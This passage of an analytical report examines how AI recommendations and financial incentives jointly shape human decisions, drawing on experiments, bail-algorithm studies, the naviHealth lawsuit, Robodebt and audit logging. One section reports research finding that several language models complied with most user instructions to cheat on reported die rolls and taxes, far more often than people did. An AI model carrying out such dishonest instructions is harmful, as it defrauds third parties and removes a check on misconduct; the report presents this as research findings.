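A reviewer who gets a bonus for denying claims might follow the system when it recommends denial and override it when it recommends payment. An experimenter would mistake this selective adherence for automation bias if they tested only recommendations to deny, or for independence if they tested only recommendations to pay.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both tendencies in three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, members of the public received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, and they overrode its prediction.

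The second experiment repeated this test and again found no automation bias. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both participants and timing, so it cannot show which of these mattered. The evidence for selective adherence in this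 work therefore comes from members of the public, not officials.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The researchers conclude that officers can correct a faulty system, but that a fair system may not correct an officer's bias.

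These experiments show that people's existing beliefs influence which advice they follow. They don't show the effect of a motive, because no participant earned more by reaching a particular answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also compared algorithmic advice with human advice rather than with no advice, so their results cannot fill in the insurer's table.

### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave people a financial reason to follow bad advice. Their 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of 1 earned £0.50 and a report of 6 earned £3, although the researchers paid these earnings to only a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5 across a large group.

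Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. A person had written some of it, and GPT-J, an early language model, had generated the rest. These were the results when participants did not know which source their advice came from:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone was honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |
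| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human advice to be dishonest | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest made no difference. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice did not change this. Participants who read advice to lie also rated lying as more justifiable, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people use such advice as an excuse.

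Every group could earn more by lying, so the experiment covers only the "bonus" column of the insurer's table. If we assume that nobody would lie without being paid for it, the average report in both unpaid groups, which make up the other column, would be 3.5. Pay alone would then add 0.48 to the average, advice alone would add nothing, and the two together would add 1.09. The Shapley value would attribute 0.785 of the 1.09 to pay and 0.305 to advice, or 72% and 28%.

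On that assumption, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The reverse holds in the insurer's trial, where the two pressures mostly duplicate each other. The pattern resembles the case of the reviewer who would be ashamed to refuse a claim purely for money and needs the recommendation as an excuse. But if some people would also lie without payment when advised to, the advice would deserve a larger share. The researchers could have settled this by adding unpaid groups.

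### Delegating the lie to a machine

An AI system can also carry out a dishonest act that a person wants done. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues again used die rolls in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), this time paying 1 to 6 US cents according to the number reported. The 597 participants in the first study either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report them. The researchers varied how explicit the instructions had to be.

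| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. The categories are not perfectly comparable, because the first row records what people did and the others record what they asked for, but the pattern was the same when the researchers analysed the numbers reported.

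The insurer's manager who sets a claims system to "maximise savings" is in a similar position to someone setting the dial, and never has to tell anyone to refuse a valid claim. Honesty differed by about 60 points between the most and least explicit ways of instructing the machine, which is a good reason for an investigator to ask who chose the settings and what the options were. Every group had the same financial incentive, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of the money itself.

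The later studies compared how machines and people respond to instructions. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model, and another 975 people received instructions and earned money for complying. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. In a similar study about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating. Across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of these requests.

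Adding an explicit prohibition to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The results about people are less likely to become outdated. They suggest that human reviewers are a real obstacle to improper instructions, and that an organisation removes this obstacle if it replaces them with software that complies.

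### Accountability and pay for accuracy

If people follow wrong advice because checking takes effort, holding them accountable or paying them to be right should reduce their errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability in 1998 with professional pilots in a simulator. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

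The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing indications that they would have expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely recalls finding grounds for denial in a file could be making the same mistake.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning problems and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. In the third, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Because participants received the bonus and feedback together, the improvement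 could have come from either.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, separated the effects of advice and money. They asked questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The language model they used almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could answer or decline. In the last of five experiments, with 853 participants, the researchers varied whether AI advice appeared on the screen and whether money was at stake. With money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered.

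| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 65% | 61% |
| AI advice shown | 99% | 93% |

The Shapley value requires these four rates. The advice raised the answering rate by 34 points without money and by 32 points with it, so its share is the average, +33 points. The money lowered the rate by 4 points without advice and by 6 points with it, so its share is −5 points. Together these shares account for the rise from 65% to 93%. The order in which the two are added hardly matters here, because each has nearly the same effect with or without the other. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the advice would weaken the effect of the money, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that varied both.

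Money also made people more sceptical of the advice. In an earlier experiment, 843 participants could choose whether to consult the AI. Those with money at stake consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for the rest. Having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, but people with no access to the AI got 27% or 28% right.

The design is right for dividing responsibility, but the motive differs from the reviewer's. The money rewarded correct answers, so it worked against the wrong advice. A bonus for denials works in the same direction as a recommendation to deny, and a decision can be overdetermined only when both pressures favour it. Advice and money acted almost independently in this experiment, but this is therefore no evidence that a recommendation and a bonus would do so at the insurer.

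### Deciding before seeing the advice

To separate influence from agreement, some researchers record people's decisions before showing them the advice, then let them revise.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this method with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries, who made 736 decisions. After answering a multiple-choice question, each doctor saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

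Doctors adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Chanda and colleagues say that this is not automation bias, because they would expect automation bias to make doctors give up nearly all of their correct answers. That test is much stricter than the usual definition, under which doctors show automation bias whenever they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one on a machine's advice. They did so in 17 of the 48 cases where they could have.

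Doctors mostly gave up a correct answer when they thought the sources supported the wrong one. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the wrong answer. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, so doctors may instead have read the sources more generously because they already found the wrong answer convincing. The task also made everyone examine the sources, which a busy doctor might not do.

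A changed answer is good evidence of influence but not proof. In 17 of the 23 cases in which doctors gave up a correct answer, the model's answer was wrong. In the other six it must have been right, so those doctors changed their minds for some other reason. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing advice would have shown how often this happens.

The insurer could use the same method by having reviewers record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. Its trial suggests that, with the bonus in force, reviewers would provisionally deny 60 of every 100 claims. If a recommendation to deny then had its usual effect, they would end up denying 80. The recommendation would have made the difference in the 20 claims that changed. The record would not show whether the bonus had made the difference in the other 60, because reviewers would already know about the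 bonus when they made the provisional decision.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also weaken its influence, because people tend to stick to their first answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then received a randomly assigned AI recommendation, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their choice. The 81% who revised it nearly all moved toward the recommendation, but made only about half the suggested change. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

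Choi and colleagues always asked for a first choice before giving the advice, so they could not tell how much more influence the advice would have had if it had come first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software, in which suggestions helped significantly if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly at all afterwards. The two findings conflict on how much late advice helps, and neither concerns people with a personal interest in the answer.

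### From laboratory stakes to a bonus

The sums in these experiments were tiny, and Choi and colleagues' participants were not managing real pensions. A larger payment would not necessarily produce a larger effect. A reviewer's bonus may be worth far more than a few cents per die roll, but a dishonest denial also harms an identifiable claimant, and the reviewer could lose their job. There is some evidence that small lies in the laboratory reflect conduct elsewhere. Leib and colleagues note that people who lie about die rolls are also more likely to travel on public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason. This suggests that the task identifies people who are more prone to dishonesty, but it does not show how many of them would refuse a valid claim for a given sum.

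The advice was also wrong far more often than an organisation would normally tolerate. It was wrong in half the cases for one group in the trial in Pakistan, on 12 of 40 mammograms after the trust-building phase, and on nearly every film question. People who see errors this often have more chances to notice that something is wrong. Reviewers whose system is almost always right may have stopped checking its advice by the time it fails. But they may also know their own system's weaknesses better than a volunteer who has used one for an hour.

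Working conditions also matter. Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists unlimited time, whereas a claims reviewer may have a few minutes per file, a target to meet and colleagues earning the same bonus. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that neither die rolls nor their tax task allowed collusion. The experiments therefore provide evidence that advice and money can each change decisions, but weaker evidence of how large either effect would be at a particular employer.

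None of these experiments varied both the advice and a payment for reaching a particular answer, but such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could hire experienced reviewers to judge closed claims whose correct outcome is known, show half of the reviewers a recommendation to deny, and pay half of each group extra for denials. No policyholder would lose money. If the true rates were those in the insurer's table, the separate effects of 60 and 50 points would add up to 40 points more than the joint effect of 70. With 100 independent decisions in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be about 16 points in either direction. Several decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, so in practice the researchers would need more than 400 decisions in total.

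## Deployed systems: field studies and investigations

Organisations that rely on an AI system rarely switch it off for an experiment, so researchers study the effect of its recommendations by comparing cases that received one with similar cases that did not. The table applies the four main study designs to the insurer.

| Design | How it would work at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Reviewers see the recommendation for a random half of claims | Reviewers may apply what they learn from the system to the other half |
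| Sharp cut-off | Compare claims just above and just below the score that triggers "deny" | The result applies only to borderline claims |
| Policy change | Compare decisions before and after the insurer introduces the recommendation | Other things may change at the same time |
| Software fault | Compare claims that received a wrong score with similar claims that received a correct one | Faults are rare, and reviewers may notice them |

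Much of this research concerns US courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay bail to leave jail, often using a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Many judges face elections, and voters may blame them for releasing someone who then commits a crime.

### Randomised trials in court

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of nearly 1,900 cases. The score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall, but there were tentative signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it classified as risky.

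A small average effect can therefore hide larger effects in opposite directions. The insurer would have this problem if its system recommended payment for some claims and denial for others, because the effects of the two kinds of recommendation on the overall denial rate could cancel out. It would need to report each effect separately.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, and develops a method for comparing decisions made by a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. Such comparisons can show whether the human improves on the software, but not how much of a decision to attribute to each, since a judge who adds no accuracy still makes every decision.

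The Utah study also shows why the definition of the outcome matters. It counts defendants as released if the judge requires no cash bail, but some of them do not go free. In the model of the insurer, the insurer does whatever the reviewer decides (O = R). That equation would sometimes be false in the Utah courts, so an analyst who wanted to explain time spent in jail would need to know what happened after the hearing.

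### The cover that a recommendation gives

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a formula classified a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the formula stayed the same.

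Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges required no money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, this rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which did not receive the recommendation against money bail. If the recommendation never made a judge stricter, the probability of necessity is 15/46, so about a third of the lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases after the law would not have happened without it.

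That figure covers everything the law changed for these defendants, including a new requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore looked at how judges treated the boundary between low and moderate risk before the law, and estimated that they were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for the recommendation. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But they also had a milder risk label and were less likely to have a felony conviction, so Albright subtracted the gap that had existed before the law. Albright also allowed for judges who had previously ignored the risk level,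 and found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

Albright argues that the recommendation influenced judges who already had the prediction because it made mistakes less damaging to them. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, because a recommendation that only repeated a known prediction should have changed nothing. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, and whose low risk was already obvious.

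But the evidence about blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites reports that judges in New York told courts they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may instead have followed the recommendation because that was easier than giving reasons for departing from it, or because elected legislators had approved it, which would give it an authority that an insurer's software would not have.

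If Albright is right, the insurer's two pressures interact. A recommendation to deny would protect the reviewer if the denial later proved wrong, so pursuing the bonus would be safer. Some reviewers would then deny a claim only when both pressures were present.

The study also shows that what is called "the AI" can combine one party's formula with another party's cut-off. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4, instead of 14, would have matched how often judges were already lenient. The state chose 14, but the same formula could have been used with either. Similarly, if an insurer buys a score from a vendor and chooses the level at which "deny" appears on the screen, some of the recommendation's effect is due to the insurer's choice.

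### Recommendations before an election

The closest field study to the insurer's problem is *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), which examines judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and how often defendants missed court or reoffended changed little.

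The timing is good evidence that a personal motive changes how people respond to a recommendation, because there is no obvious reason for defendants to become more dangerous before an election and less dangerous after it. This resembles the row of the insurer's trial in which the system recommends denial, with the election in place of the bonus.

The comparison does not show what the same judges would have done before an election without a recommendation. They might have detained the same high-risk defendants anyway, in which case the election influenced their decisions independently and only appeared to make them follow recommendations more often. Researchers could test this by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off for detention. If the difference in detention rates grew before elections, the recommendation and the electoral motive would be reinforcing each other.

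### Are overrides any good?

An override shows that the recommendation did not determine the decision, but overriding may make the decision better or worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured the quality of judges' overrides of a bail algorithm. They had to estimate it, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

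Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a software-generated score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring cases. For a time, a fault in the software produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been, and report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

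These findings are compatible. The Allegheny workers had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, which helped them notice when a score did not fit. The judges were mostly overriding a formula that was working as intended. Human review may therefore work well against corrupted data but poorly against ordinary prediction errors.

Neither finding shows what reviewers would do if they were paid to reach a particular answer. An insurer's reviewer may be able to recognise a faulty recommendation to deny a claim and still not want to correct it.

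Mistakes in a recommendation can also reveal its influence. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that when someone miscalculated the recommended sentence under official guidelines, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed. Because the error had nothing to do with the crime, its effect is better evidence of influence than ordinary agreement between judges and guidelines. An insurer could look for similar errors in its own records.

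### naviHealth and the length-of-stay target

Field studies estimate average effects but reveal little about why an organisation set its targets or how managers enforced them. The best evidence on these questions often comes from leaked documents, former employees and official inquiries.

The most relevant case is naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. These insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so they keep more money when patients spend fewer days in nursing homes. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with a database of 6 million earlier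 patients.

Ross and Herman (2023) of the health news outlet STAT obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. According to the documents, the company gave care coordinators, the clinical staff who follow patients through their stay, a target for keeping to the software's predictions. The combined stays of each coordinator's patients had to be less than 3% over the predicted total in 2022, and less than 1% over it in 2023. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target required their stays to total less than 101 days.

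Former coordinators said that managers watched these figures closely and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals that included the target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she attributed to her caseload. Other employees complained in internal messages that patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics were losing their cover.

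UnitedHealth told the reporters that it neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. According to naviHealth, the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was not applied to the care of individual patients. The company said a supervisor would look at the reasons if a coordinator missed the target.

The two accounts agree that the target existed but disagree about how strictly managers enforced it. Ross and Herman interviewed only a few former employees, and those who agree to speak to reporters may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The interviews are therefore strong evidence of how the target could influence a decision, but weak evidence of how often it did.

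### A doctor's decision at the end of the chain

UnitedHealth Group's main defence, set out in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), is that only medical directors, who are doctors, can deny cover. It says care coordinators may approve further care, but a case goes to a medical director if they cannot establish that the care is medically necessary. According to the company, the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It offered to produce documents showing that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied.

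Even if all of this is true, the software and the target could still have caused denials. A medical director can deny only the cases that a coordinator refers. Suppose a coordinator refers a case only because the predicted date has arrived and the target is close, and would otherwise have approved another week. If the director then denies the request without having seen the prediction or the target, the patient has still lost cover because of them. The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay, so its prediction can affect when a case is considered for referral.

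There is some evidence that medical directors used the predictions. nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman found that, two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate to argue that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative".

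This was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer. A doctor who cites a prediction may also have reached the same conclusion from the medical notes. The citation shows that the director saw the prediction and considered it relevant, which is more than the company acknowledges, but it doesn't show that the prediction changed the decision.

### Paying for agreement and paying for denials

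naviHealth's reported target differs from the bonus in the insurer's case. The bonus rewards a particular outcome, denial, whatever the system recommends. The target rewards keeping to the system's prediction. This difference changes how the two pressures combine.

A bonus for denials can lead a reviewer to deny a claim without any recommendation from the system, but a reward for agreeing with the system has no effect unless the system makes a recommendation. If a reviewer denies a claim only because the system recommended denial and the insurer rewarded agreement, the recommendation and the reward are both but-for causes of the denial.

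When the system recommends paying a claim, a reviewer rewarded for agreeing with it will pay more often, while one rewarded for denials will pay less often. An investigator who has only a vague description of a pay scheme could therefore learn a lot from these claims about which behaviour it rewards.

Suppose the insurer replaced its bonus with a reward for agreement, and this raised the denial rate under a recommendation to deny from 70% to 90%. Without a recommendation, the rate would remain at 10%. The Shapley value can then compare the two schemes:

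| Pay scheme | Extra denials per 100 claims | Recommendation's share | Pay scheme's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for denials | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Reward for agreement | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The reward for agreement produces more denials, but its share is only a third as large. A manager could use this result to shift responsibility to the vendor while making claimants worse off. The shares do not show who chose to combine the recommendation and the reward. An investigator should therefore also examine the manager's decision, especially if the manager knew which claims the system tended to recommend denying.

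The naviHealth target, as Ross and Herman describe it, was a mixture of the two. It was tied to the software's prediction, but coordinators missed it only when their patients stayed too long in total, so early departures could offset longer stays. In effect, the software set a limit on total days, and the target discouraged coordinators from exceeding it. A longer prediction would have eased the pressure to discharge patients, whereas a simple bonus for early discharge would have maintained it whatever the software predicted.

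The company offered to show that medical directors earned nothing extra for denials, but that addresses only one of these incentives. Even if it is true, it does not settle whether coordinators had a reason to keep to the prediction.

### What the Senate inquiry found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines the large insurers UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. It is based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare initially denied its Medicare Advantage members' requests for advance approval.

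| Type of request | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in post-hospital facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall rate barely changed, so a general policy shift is unlikely to explain the ninefold increase at skilled nursing facilities. The staff also found no sign that members' need for this care had fallen.

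If the 2022 rate would have matched the 2019 rate without the intervening changes, the probability of necessity for those changes together would be (12.6 − 1.4)/12.6, or 89%. That figure cannot be attributed to nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare was also transferring work to naviHealth, testing other software and, according to Ross and Herman, tightening control over staff. The company says that nH Predict did not decide whether patients could enter a facility, and that an internal presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong.

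Another mismatch is that the Senate figures concern requests made before care began, while the staff target concerned how long patients stayed after admission. Both could reflect the same policy of reducing nursing care, but a rise in refused admissions does not measure the target's effect.

The date of the change is also uncertain. The Senate staff describe 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began providing some of these services in July 2019. A researcher comparing denials before and after naviHealth's arrival would get different results depending on the date used, and would need to know what work naviHealth took over at each stage.

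Some of the most useful evidence concerns how the insurers chose their software. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those needing human review. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster reviews and more denials, and the company attributed the additional denials to finding evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Its committee tentatively approved the model the following month. The minutes don't show that the additional denials were correct, though the original reviewers may well have missed such evidence.

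CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In 2022, CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". These documents show that the financial motive could influence which software an insurer used. Treating the software and the motive as independent pressures would therefore overlook the managers who connected them.

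At Humana, denials of requests for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to assess those requests. The investigating staff could not establish how far Humana used automation to deny requests. When denials rise after an organisation introduces software, the increase could also have come from what managers taught their reviewers.

### Where the lawsuit stands

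In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The two surviving contract claims depend largely on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

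If doctors made every decision but relied heavily on nH Predict, a court would have to decide whether this satisfied the promise, but it might never need to calculate how much the software contributed.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the patients access to much of the evidence needed to study the pressures on staff. The court ordered the defendants to produce records from November 2017 onwards on how they evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and the medical directors involved. It rejected their argument that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors could deny cover. It also ordered them to produce documents about the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth.

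The records from before July 2019 could show whether targets and training changed when UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict. However, the court did not require the defendants to hand over the software's source code, data or rules. Without these, an expert could study what happened after each prediction but could not rerun the software to see what it would have predicted for a patient with different characteristics.

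The defendants had trouble collecting nearly nine years of records, and InsuranceNewsNet reported that the court gave them until 29 April to produce them. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the court allowed the defendants to amend their formal answer to the claims and gave the patients until 14 October to submit expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). An earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) shows that this evidence is meant to support a request for the case to proceed as a class action. As of that hearing, the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealthcare had broken its promise.

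Even so, social media posts have presented it as settled fact that UnitedHealth used an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) responded to these posts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The figure comes from the patients' allegation about how often denials were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the figure is not the error rate for all denials. A reversal also doesn't show whether the software, the target or the doctor caused the mistake.

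### Robodebt: a rule in place of a recommendation

Australia's Robodebt scheme reached a similar result with much simpler technology. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to disprove the difference or repay the money.

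The method fails for anyone with an irregular income. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. The scheme could therefore demand repayment for the 13 fortnights in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission could compel witnesses and obtain confidential government documents. It established that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal sent to the cabinet did not explain the problem. A study of average effects could have counted the incorrect debts but not identified who had received the warning.

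Robodebt is easier to analyse than the insurer's case because its software did not advise an official who stood to gain from a particular answer. Ministers and officials wanted savings and adopted an averaging rule that they expected to produce them. That goal led to the use of the software, which then produced the debts, so the two were not separate pressures that could each have produced the debts alone. Most of the false debts would not have existed without the averaging rule.

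Automation mattered mainly because it increased the scheme's scale. Staff could have applied the same unlawful rule by hand, but they could not have sent so many demands so quickly, and they might have asked employers for payslips. When the government removed most of this checking, it also removed the people who would otherwise have acted as reviewers. That left responsibility with those who designed, approved and defended the scheme, although it took a royal commission to establish this.

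### The Minab school strike

An investigation can do little to establish responsibility until someone publishes its findings. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes AI, which had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

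These explanations could all be partly true. Old intelligence might have identified the school as a military site, and a person who checked the site or acted on a warning might have stopped the strike. In that case, the false information and the failure to check it would both pass the but-for test. But if commanders had selected the target without the system, relying less on AI would not have saved the children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the public evidence does not establish which explanation is correct.

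## What audit logs can and cannot establish

An investigator with access to an organisation's records can examine a single decision without relying on averages or leaked documents. Suppose a policyholder challenges one of the insurer's denials, and the insurer kept an ideal audit log. The table shows the log's entries for that claim. The entries, like the rest of the case, are invented.

| What the log records | Entry for this claim | Question it answers |
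|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and inputs | Version 4.2; recommends denial at a score of 70 or more, a cut-off the manager chose; 31-page file | What produced the recommendation, and who chose the settings? |
| Recommendation and confidence | Deny; score of 74 | What did the system advise, and how close was it to advising payment? |
| When the recommendation appeared | 10:02:05, three seconds after the reviewer opened the claim | Did it appear early enough to influence the decision? |
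| Judgement before seeing the advice | None | Which way was the reviewer leaning? |
| Evidence opened | Claim form and policy terms, but not the medical record | What could the reviewer have based the decision on? |
| Time spent | 70 seconds | Was there time to check the recommendation? |
| Final decision and reason | Deny at 10:03:12; "not medically necessary" | What did the reviewer decide, and on what stated ground? |
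| Targets in force | Bonus for denials | What did the reviewer stand to gain? |

Some of these entries are more informative when read together. The reviewer gave a medical reason without opening the medical record, so that reason is doubtful. The score was 74 and the manager had set the cut-off at 70, so the system would have recommended payment if the cut-off had been 75.

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logging concentrates on technical events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion over who was meant to check what. The paper proposes that logs also record each transfer of authority, each point at which a person was supposed to check the system, and who was responsible for the final decision.

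Even an accurate entry may not be enough to answer a court's question. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it classifies the events in the same terms as the question and includes the relation between them on which the answer depends. For example, the entry "Opened document 7" does not show that the reviewer skipped the medical record unless the log also identifies document 7.

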